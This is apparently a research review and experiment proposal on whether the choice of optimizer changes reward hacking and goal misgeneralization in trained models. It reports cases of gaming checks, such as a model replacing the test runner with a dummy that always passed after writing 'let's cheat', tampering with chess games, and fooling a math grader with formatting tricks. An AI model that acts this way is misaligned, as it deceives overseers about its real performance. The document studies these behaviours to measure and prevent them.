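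Pion, the proposed remedy, keeps the strong patterns and shrinks the weak ones. Each of its later filtering passes replaces a relative strength $\sigma$ with $2.5\sigma^3 - 1.5\sigma^5$, which leaves 1 unchanged but cuts 0.3 to 0.06. Pion beat AdamW once it also treated each attention head separately. A reversed filter that boosted the weak patterns left accuracy at its starting level. This is good evidence that the treatment of weak patterns matters, but the household results show that Muon doesn't always fail.

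Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, trained two small models to repair software. Several Adam runs declined, while a full recipe built around Muon kept improving. The evidence does not fully support the title, because the researchers generally plotted the longest available run for each setup, and the full recipe also changed the penalties and the advantage calculation.

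None of these studies measured reward hacking. In the software experiment, the reported success rate couldn't have shown it, because the same tests determined both reward and success. A patch that special-cased those tests would have counted as a repair.

### What the results predict about hacking

A faster optimizer could make reward hacking more or less likely, depending on whether the model finds the hack or the honest solution first. In the 3B comparison, Muon at its higher learning rate reached 75% success in less than half the steps that AdamW needed at its usual rate, and it might learn to exploit a flawed test just as quickly. But it would also learn the task sooner, and a hack earns a smaller advantage when the model often succeeds honestly, as in the group where a correct solution and a hack had equal advantages.

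SGD's sparse updates also allow opposite predictions about reward hacking. They might preserve more of the model's earlier behavior, including its habit of following instructions, or they might mainly reinforce the easiest way to get reward. A capable coding model can already overwrite a test file, so training only has to make this more frequent, and changing very few weights may be enough. The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much behavior has changed.

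Muon might amplify a reward hack while it is still rare, for the same reason it amplifies noise. When only a few attempts contain a hack, its contribution to the gradient may be one of the weak patterns, which Muon enlarges. Pion would suppress it, at least until the hack became common enough to dominate the gradient. This is speculative, since nobody has measured whether a hack first appears among a gradient's weak or strong patterns.

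*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) challenges all of these predictions by suggesting that the optimizer doesn't matter. It adapts a set of simple grid-based safety tests for language models and concludes that hacking results from optimizing proxy objectives with capable models, not from particular training choices. That may well be right about where training eventually leads, but the optimizer could still affect when hacking starts. The timing matters much more to a developer who stops before the model finds the hack than to one who keeps training until the reward stops rising.

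### Equal reward and equal distance

Comparing hacking rates after the same number of training steps would mostly show which optimizer learns faster. Suppose that after 200 steps one model hacks in 30% of its attempts and earns an average reward of 0.8, while a model trained with a different optimizer hacks in 10% and earns 0.4. The second optimizer may be safer, or its model may hack less only because it has learned less so far.

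Comparing how often two models hack is more informative when they earn the same measured reward. If both earn 0.6, one might solve 50% of the problems and hack 10%, while the other solves 30% and hacks 30%. Because the two shares must add up to 60%, any extra hacking replaces honest success. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for image generators. It trains every method until a score for visual appeal approaches 6.0, then compares the images on other measures of quality. It also repeats the comparison over a range of scores, in case the chosen score happens to favor one method.

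The models' distance from the starting model matters as well. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which averages, over answers $y$ from the trained model $\pi$, how much more probable that model makes them than the starting model $\pi_0$ did. A standard inequality limits how much the hacking rate can have changed to $\sqrt{D/2}$. With $D=0.02$, for example, it can have risen by at most 10 percentage points. If one optimizer produces less hacking only because it moves the model less, a developer could get the same benefit by training for fewer steps or by adding a penalty on $D$, without switching optimizers.

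Many training setups already contain such a penalty, but two optimizers given the same penalty may still end up at different distances. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, derives a bound on the evaluator's error that grows with distance, but also shows that distance alone can't rank methods by their vulnerability to hacking. Vulnerability also depends on where the scoring mistakes lie. For example, two models can move equally far, one by changing its writing style and the other by exploiting a mistake in the scoring.

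### Measuring hacking and its spread

Measuring a hacking rate also requires a way to recognize hacks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with exploitable rewards, without teaching them about the hacks beforehand or penalizing distance from the starting model. They tried to build one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote something like "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, which Kimi never did.

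To see whether hacking spread beyond the training tasks, the researchers tested the models on other tasks before and after training. One was ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In another, the model played chess against a very strong program and could tamper with the game. After training, the models tried to hack much more often and succeeded more often. Attempts and successes should be counted separately because an optimizer could make a model better at hacking without making it more inclined to try.

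The hacking spread unevenly. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they found and then stopped, and they hacked much less outside software engineering. Tests for wider misbehavior, such as sabotage or emergent misalignment, showed almost no change. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks more than a general drive for reward. Comparing optimizers only on the training tasks would not reveal this difference.

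They also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, which they list as a possible reason it never discovered a hack in one of the environments. A badly tuned optimizer can look safe because the model has learned very little.

Studies of reward hacking normally avoid such problems by not varying the optimizer. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for instance, uses the same optimizer settings in every condition. It also starts from models that predate the routine use of verifiable rewards, so that any hacking comes from the experiment and not from earlier training. These choices make sense for a study of other remedies, but they leave the optimizer's effect unmeasured.

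### Direct comparisons with SAM and a relative

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept Adam but changed the gradient it receives. Like SAM, their method uses a second gradient from a point slightly uphill. If $g$ is the first gradient, $g'$ the second and $\varepsilon$ the scale of the uphill step, Adam receives

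$$g + \gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon}.$$

When $\gamma=\varepsilon$, this is $g'$, the gradient SAM would use, except that SAM fixes the length of the uphill step. The extra term steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the reward.

The argument for flatness is that similar answers usually deserve similar rewards. If the measured reward differs sharply between two similar answers, it is probably wrong for at least one of them. A model in a flat region is less likely to be relying on such an error. However, the proof assumes that answers vary continuously, with Gaussian noise, whereas text is discrete.

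In the clearest test, a small language model graded answers to school math problems, and the model in training learned to fool it with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. The researchers then checked the true accuracy:

| Training method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Adam alone | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Adam with a KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
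| Adam with gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Adam alone left the larger model far worse than before training, and gradient regularization prevented this. The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds. In a separate experiment on summaries, the researchers addressed the distance problem by plotting a trusted score against KL divergence, both for ordinary KL penalties and for a variant that repeatedly resets the reference model. No strength of the ordinary penalty matched the variant, which they believe also finds flatter regions. They didn't make that plot for gradient regularization, so some of its benefit could still come from a difference in distance.

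*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators and reduces reward hacking by smoothing both the reward model and the generator's weights.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training, gradient regularization and SAM on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured the true reward on versions without the loophole.

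| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

SAM and gradient regularization delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. SAM looked much safer after one pass, but the difference was gone after two. This fits the view that the optimizer affects timing more than the final outcome.

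Ackermann and colleagues warn that a flat region can also be wrong, and this may explain the collapse. A loophole that works on every problem doesn't depend on the exact wording of an answer, so a model that exploits it could be in a very flat region. The dummy test program in the GPT-OSS experiment is this kind of hack, while the use of brackets to get past the math grader looks more fragile.

The projection method trains briefly on clean examples, finds the main directions in which the weights change, and then restricts reinforcement learning updates to those directions. Deng and colleagues chose it because the main direction of change drifted more during hacking runs than during clean ones. The drift may be a result of learning the hack rather than a cause of it. Unlike SAM, the method needs clean examples. The researchers call the study preliminary, and they report one result per method,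 with the same learning rate for all.

### When pretraining used a different optimizer

An experiment with SGD, Adam and Muon would face a further problem, because the optimizer used in pretraining has already shaped the model. Qu and colleagues pretrained one language model with Muon and one with Adam, then fine-tuned each model separately with each optimizer. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of perplexity before, so lower is better.

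| Fine-tuning optimizer | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |

Each model did best when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. A researcher who tested only one model would therefore conclude that Adam or Muon is better for fine-tuning, depending on which had been used to pretrain that model.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for forgetting. At equal performance on a new task, models forgot least when they were fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting, which is evidence against the idea that it preserves earlier behavior. However, this was supervised fine-tuning, whereas SGD's very sparse updates were observed in reinforcement learning. The effect of the pretraining optimizer also varies with the amount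 of pretraining data, according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which compares models pretrained with Muon and with AdamW.

Most open models were pretrained with Adam. If one of them hacked more after reinforcement learning with Muon, Muon might have favored the hack, or it might have damaged the model's learned ability to follow instructions. Less hacking would be ambiguous too, because a damaged model may lack the skill to hack. Switching from Adam to Muon could also have contributed to Muon's collapse in the eight math experiments. Pion's success with the same models fits the noise explanation, but Pion also changes the weights along fewer directions, so it might do less damage.

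Comparing different pretrained models doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect either. Kimi K2.5 was pretrained with Muon and was already less prone to hacking than GPT-OSS 120b before the hacking experiment began. But the two models also differ in architecture, data and earlier fine-tuning, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about Muon's effect.

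## Experiments that would test the effect on goals

A small research group could measure the optimizer's effect on goals directly. It would need to train hundreds of agents, because agents that differ only in their random seeds can learn different goals. The five-by-five maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built would make this practical. Training an agent there takes about 40 minutes of GPU time, compared with about 30 hours for each agent that Langosco and colleagues trained.

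### A maze with a red and a blue target

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a red square. In ordinary levels, a blue square lies on top of the red one, so the agent sees a single purple square, and "go to red" and "go to blue" earn the same reward. In separating levels, the squares are in different places, and reaching the blue one ends the episode without reward. Red is the intended target and blue the unintended one. The walls and the agent appear only in the green color channel, so the red and blue channels show just the targets.

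The group would train agents using SGD with momentum, AdamW, Muon, and SAM (with SGD as its base optimizer). It would cross these with three brightness settings (red twice as bright as blue, equal, and blue twice as bright) and three shares of separating levels in training (none, 0.1% and 1%). In the cheese-and-dish task from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, about 1% was enough for ordinary training, so the interesting range probably lies below that. Like them, the group should train some agents only on separating levels to check that the network can learn the intended goal.

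Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish more prominent by giving the network six identical copies of the channel that showed it. This would be a poor way to compare optimizers, because identical channels always receive identical gradients. Any optimizer would therefore change the weights for all six copies by the same amount, and the first layer would learn to respond six times as strongly to the dish as to the cheese.

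Brightness works differently. If blue is $s$ times as bright as red and no training level separates them, the gradient for a blue weight is always $s$ times the gradient for the matching red weight, so SGD changes the blue weight $s$ times as much. The layer's response is the weight times the brightness, so the learned response to blue is $s^2$ times as strong as the response to red. AdamW divides out the gradient's size and changes both weights equally, so its learned response to blue is only $s$ times as strong.

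| How blue is strengthened | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as bright as red | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Six identical channels | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The table gives the learned first-layer response to blue as a multiple of the response to red, ignoring weight decay and Adam's small $\epsilon$. SAM with SGD gives the same values as SGD. Muon also keeps the proportions between the two channels, because red and blue always appear together and so belong to the same patterns in the gradient. But if the group trains the first layer with AdamW, as is usual, the Muon network's multiple falls to 2. The group has to report which layers Muon trained, and should probably try both versions. It also has to switch off any step that rescales each color channel, since that would undo the brightness setting.

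These factors suggest that preferences should depend more steeply on brightness with SGD than with AdamW, although the starting weights and the later layers also affect the goal. When red and blue are equally bright and there are no separating levels, the two colors are interchangeable, so every optimizer should produce blue-seeking agents half the time on average. Any other result would point to a mistake in the setup.

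### Deciding what an agent pursued

After training, each agent would play the same 1,000 new separating levels. An episode counts as competent if the agent reaches either square in at most twice the smallest possible number of steps. The outcome for an agent is

$$m = \frac{\text{competent episodes that reach blue first}}{\text{all competent episodes}}.$$

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured an agent's competence by its average episode length, but they note that this can be misleading. An agent that solves more than half the levels in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest can average 200 steps. Judging each episode separately avoids this problem.

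Some agents will reach blue by accident on the way to red. The group can reduce these accidents by choosing levels where the shortest route to one square doesn't cross the other, and measure the rest by making the blue square invisible. It should also balance the distances to the two squares, because otherwise an agent that goes to the nearer square could appear to prefer one color.

Since $m$ ignores incompetent episodes, the group should also report the share of episodes that are competent. If agents trained with SGD fail on most levels, a low $m$ on the rest is weak evidence about their goals. SGD might also train poorly in this game, which the group could check with a few trial runs.

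### Making the comparison fair

Each optimizer needs its own settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers for pretraining language models and found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a sign-based optimizer, and about 0.1 for AdamW. It also found that tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast, so many published comparisons used a weak baseline.

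*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) recommends treating the tuning procedure as part of the training algorithm and tuning every algorithm for the same aim. In the maze study, that aim should be reward on levels from the training distribution. If the group picked settings by how often agents reached red in the test, it would use information that a developer facing goal misgeneralization doesn't have.

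Testing thirty random settings per optimizer, with three agents per setting, would take about 240 GPU-hours in total. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the group should widen the range. It should also repeat the whole search with new seeds. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) did this for two optimizers and found that the search sometimes picked different settings, which could change the optimizers' rankings on individual problems. A hundred agents trained at one learning rate can't show whether a result would hold at another that earns equal reward. Training some AdamW agents at a second learning rate that performs nearly as well would show how much that choice affects the goal.

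The group should compare agents after equal compute and also at equal reward. Equal compute is the practical comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. It differs from an equal number of steps because SAM computes two gradients per step. Muon may add little training time. In the household-task experiments by Ruan and colleagues, its optimizer step took 1.8 times as long as AdamW's, but total training time rose by only 1.2%.

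When comparing optimizers at equal reward, the group should measure reward only on ordinary levels. If 1% of levels are separating, an agent that always goes to blue can't average more than 0.99, so requiring an overall average of 0.995 would exclude every such agent and make all optimizers look safe.

Comparing optimizers at checkpoints from the middle of a run is also unreliable if the learning rate falls during training. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers changed as the rate fell. Experimenters could keep the rate constant, or run complete schedules of several lengths and compare the runs that end at the same reward.

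A further control would separate the shape of an update from its length. For each weight matrix, the program computes both an AdamW update and a Muon update, then applies

$$\Delta W = \lVert \Delta W_{\text{AdamW}}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta W_{\text{Muon}}}{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{Muon}}\rVert}.$$

One experiment would train with steps that have Muon's direction and AdamW's size. Ruan and colleagues scaled Muon down to roughly AdamW's step size, but this also changed how step sizes were distributed across layers, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the update's shape. Matching the step size separately for each matrix would avoid this problem.

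### How many agents the study needs

For each seed, all four optimizers should start from the same weights, so that researchers can compare outcomes within a matched set of agents. This helps if the starting weights influence which goal an agent learns, but the matched agents may diverge so much during training that the benefit is small.

The trained agent is the unit of analysis. Suppose the group trains $n$ agents with one optimizer and tests each on $m_e$ episodes. The variance of their average outcome is

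$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m_e}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between agents and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between episodes of one agent. More episodes reduce only the second term. If five of ten agents always go to red and five always go to blue, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, however many episodes each agent plays. Treating 10,000 episodes as independent would give 0.5 points, and almost any difference between optimizers would then look significant.

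Comparing too few agents can mislead even when the analysis uses the right unit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs on a simulated running task that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the true shares of blue-seeking agents are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the required number per optimizer is about

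$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For 50% against 30%, this is $7.84\times0.46/0.04$, or about 90. The table adds other cases and their cost.

| Aim | Agents per optimizer | GPU-hours, small maze | GPU-hours, CoinRun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell 50% from 30% | 90 | 60 | 2,700 |
| Tell 50% from 40% | 385 | 257 | 11,550 |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-500 goal once | 1,500 | 1,000 | 45,000 |
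| Tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 250 | 11,700 | 7,800 | 351,000 |

The third row comes from solving $1-(1-1/500)^n=0.95$. The last row shows that even in the small maze, it would take a great deal of compute to establish that an optimizer doubles the frequency of a rare goal.

The formula assumes that every agent always goes to the same color, which is the worst case. If many agents have mixed preferences and the standard deviation between agents is 0.3, about 35 per optimizer are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Matched starting weights could reduce the number further. For matched agents, the calculation uses the standard deviation $s_d$ of the differences within pairs and the smallest difference $\Delta$ worth detecting:

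$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\,s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating $s_d$ from a pilot with, for example, ten seeds. If the outcomes of matched agents had a correlation of 0.5, the number of agents in the first row would fall from 90 to about 45. But a ten-seed pilot gives only a rough estimate of $s_d$, and the required number of agents depends on $s_d^2$, so the group should plan for more agents than the pilot suggests.

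Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that when data violate a standard test's assumptions, its error rate can differ from the expected one. If agents split into red-seekers and blue-seekers, their results are far from normally distributed. A permutation test is safer here. It randomly swaps the optimizer labels within each matched pair many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one.

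With 90 agents in each of the 36 combinations, the study would need 3,240 agents and about 2,160 GPU-hours, or eleven days on eight GPUs. SAM would increase the GPU time. Comparing SGD with all three alternatives also creates three chances of a false positive, and correcting for this raises the number of agents per combination from 90 to about 120.

Averaging over the brightness settings would be a mistake because it could hide opposite effects. If the share of blue-seekers is 20 percentage points lower with SGD than with AdamW when red is brighter, and 20 points higher when blue is brighter, the average difference is zero. Testing directly for this reversal would need only about 45 agents per combination of optimizer and brightness setting, because the two differences are 40 points apart.

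### When the goal becomes fixed

If two optimizers lead to different goals, the group could switch from one to the other partway through training to find out when the difference arises. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of blue-seeking agents after full training with optimizers A and B, and $p(t)$ the share after a switch from A to B at time $t$. Then

$$f(t)=\frac{p(t)-p_B}{p_A-p_B}$$

is the fraction of A's effect that survives. If $f(t)$ is near 1, the goal was mostly fixed before the switch. If it is near 0, B could still change it.

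Brown and Young found that agents often keep preferences from an earlier training stage, and their model suggests that the goal is settled fairly early. In the model, the gradient is proportional to

$$\left(1-\frac{v}{v^*}\right)\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr),$$

where $v$ is the value that the agent currently gives its target, $v^*$ is the value at the end of training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $v^*=5$, the gradient is about 70 times smaller at $v=4$ than at $v=0$. Under SGD, little would then change late in training. AdamW's steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient, so a late switch from SGD to AdamW might change the goal more than the opposite switch.

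Switching also discards the optimizer's running averages and requires a new learning rate, so the group should include runs that restart the same optimizer at the same moment. It should use new seeds and only the combination where the two optimizers differed most. With a 20-point gap and 90 agents per condition, the standard error of $f(t)$ is about 0.3, which is small enough to tell an early decision from a late one but too large to date the decision precisely.

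At each switching point, the group could also fit linear probes to predict the positions of the red and blue squares from the network's hidden layers. If the probes easily recover both positions from a blue-seeking agent, the optimizer has affected which target the agent uses rather than which it represents. Altering the activity that encodes one position, as in the earlier cheese maze, would confirm this.

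The group would also train the same network with the same optimizers to imitate the shortest route to the purple square, using a fixed set of examples. This would test whether a bias toward features carries over to goals. Unlike an agent, an imitator doesn't affect its own training data. If the imitators' preferences predict the agents' preferences across brightness settings, the classifier results are more relevant to agents than they now appear.

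A smaller follow-up in CoinRun should come next, because the agent there chooses between an object and a direction rather than between two colors. Comparing two optimizers with 90 agents each would take about 5,400 GPU-hours.

### A language model with a harmless loophole

Reward hacking needs a separate experiment, because the maze's reward is correct. Suppose a small language model solves arithmetic problems whose answers are whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model is told to give a single answer, but the grader accepts any response whose last line contains the right number. A model that lists all twenty numbers there always earns the reward. This hack is harmless, and a simple program can detect it by counting the numbers in the last line.

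The group would train the model with SGD, AdamW, Muon, and SAM combined with AdamW, tuning each on the measured reward. It would also train the model with each optimizer under a strict grader that accepts only a single correct answer. The group would use these runs to measure how fast the model learns honest arithmetic with each optimizer, and so tell whether an optimizer speeds up hacking in particular or learning in general.

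To measure discovery time, the experiment should record when the first hack appears and when hacks reach, for example, 10% of attempts. The time of the first hack depends mostly on luck, so the time from the first hack to 10% is a better measure of how strongly the optimizer reinforces hacking. The analysis should record any runs that never reach 10% as "longer than the run" and use survival analysis to handle these incomplete waiting times, because dropping them would make a slow optimizer look faster than it is.

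The group would then compare hacking rates at equal measured reward and equal KL divergence from the starting model. Ideally, it would repeat the study on models pretrained with AdamW and with Muon, in case a mismatch with the pretraining optimizer explains the result.

To measure how far the hacking spreads, the group would test the trained models on three sets of new tasks without further training. The first set would have the same loophole but ask for words or letters instead of numbers. The second would have a different loophole, such as a grader that checks only an answer's first digit. In the third, the instructions would state that listing several answers earns nothing. A model that has learned a narrow trick should hack mainly in the first set. If a model also exploits the new loophole more often than it did before training, it has learned something more general.

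The household-task experiments by Ruan and colleagues give a rough idea of how large such a study would need to be. In one comparison of Muon and AdamW, the difference in success rate had a standard deviation of 16 points across five matched pairs. If hacking rates vary as much, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 21 pairs, or 23 after correcting for the small sample. Each run with their smallest model took about 85 GPU-hours, so 23 seeds for each of four optimizers would take about 7,800 GPU-hours. Short arithmetic problems should take much less compute than household tasks with up to 50 actions.

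### What each view predicts

The table covers both studies. "Imitators" are the networks trained to copy routes to the purple square.

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW, Muon and SAM reduce reliance on shortcuts | They produce fewer blue-seeking agents than SGD, especially when blue is brighter | SGD does as well or better even when blue is brighter |
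| SGD protects against shortcuts that are weaker than the intended feature | SGD does best when red is brighter and worst when blue is brighter | The ranking is the same in both cases |
| Other training choices matter more | Optimizers differ less than two good learning rates for AdamW do | A large gap remains after tuning and after matching step lengths, and exceeds the gap between learning rates |
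| Feature biases don't carry over to goals | The optimizer affects imitators and agents differently | The imitators' preferences predict the agents' at every brightness |
| The optimizer changes only when hacking starts | Discovery times differ, but hacking rates at equal reward don't | Hacking rates differ at equal reward and equal KL divergence |
| Muon amplifies rare hacks | Hacks spread faster with Muon than its speed on honest arithmetic would suggest | Hacks spread no faster than that |

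The first two views lead to different predictions when red is brighter but not when blue is, so a study that always made the unintended target stronger couldn't separate them. Dragutinović and colleagues saw this kind of reversal between SGD and Muon in a classifier when they brightened the spurious pixel. It might not occur for Muon in the maze, because the two targets always appear together in ordinary levels, whereas the pixel and the handwriting were in different parts of the image.

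A finding of no difference would rule out a very large effect, but it wouldn't establish that the optimizer is unimportant. With 90 agents per optimizer and shares near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 15 points in each direction.

### Comparing the optimizer with a few more examples

Even a clear effect might not justify changing the optimizer if a few more separating levels would achieve the same thing. The maze study can measure how many extra levels would match the effect of switching optimizers. Suppose that when 0.1% of levels are separating, half of the agents trained with SGD seek blue, but only 30% of those trained with AdamW do. If raising the share of separating levels to 0.3% also brings SGD down to 30%, then switching to AdamW has the same effect as tripling the number of separating levels, which means adding 200 levels to a training set of 100,000.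 A developer who can generate levels automatically would probably add them instead. The optimizer would be more useful where such examples are hard to produce, or where nobody has thought of the distinction they need to test.

The range of shares tested can decide the result, as the range of settings did for Choi and colleagues. At 0%, no example favors red over blue, so any protection has to come from the training method. At 10%, nearly every agent may seek red, in which case the choice of optimizer couldn't help. The group should therefore add a few shares between 0.1% and 1% for the optimizers that differ most.

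With a hackable reward, a few corrective examples may do much less. Suppose the strict grader scores a share $\beta$ of the arithmetic problems, the flawed one scores the rest, and the model can't tell which it will face. Listing all twenty numbers earns $1-\beta$ on average, while honest answers earn the model's success rate $h$. Hacking therefore pays better until

$$\beta > 1-h.$$

If a model can solve half of the problems honestly, honesty earns more reward than cheating only when more than half of the problems are strictly graded. In the maze, by contrast, a single separating level is enough to make "go to red" the better policy, even if training doesn't produce it.

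Penalizing detected hacks reduces the share of problems that need strict grading. If the strict grader subtracts $P$ points for listing several answers, the condition becomes $\beta>(1-h)/(1+P)$. With $h=0.5$ and $P=9$, strictly grading just over 5% of problems is enough. However, GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. If one attempt in a group of eight hacks and the other seven fail honestly, the hack's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The larger penalty would have its intended effect only if GRPO were run without that division.
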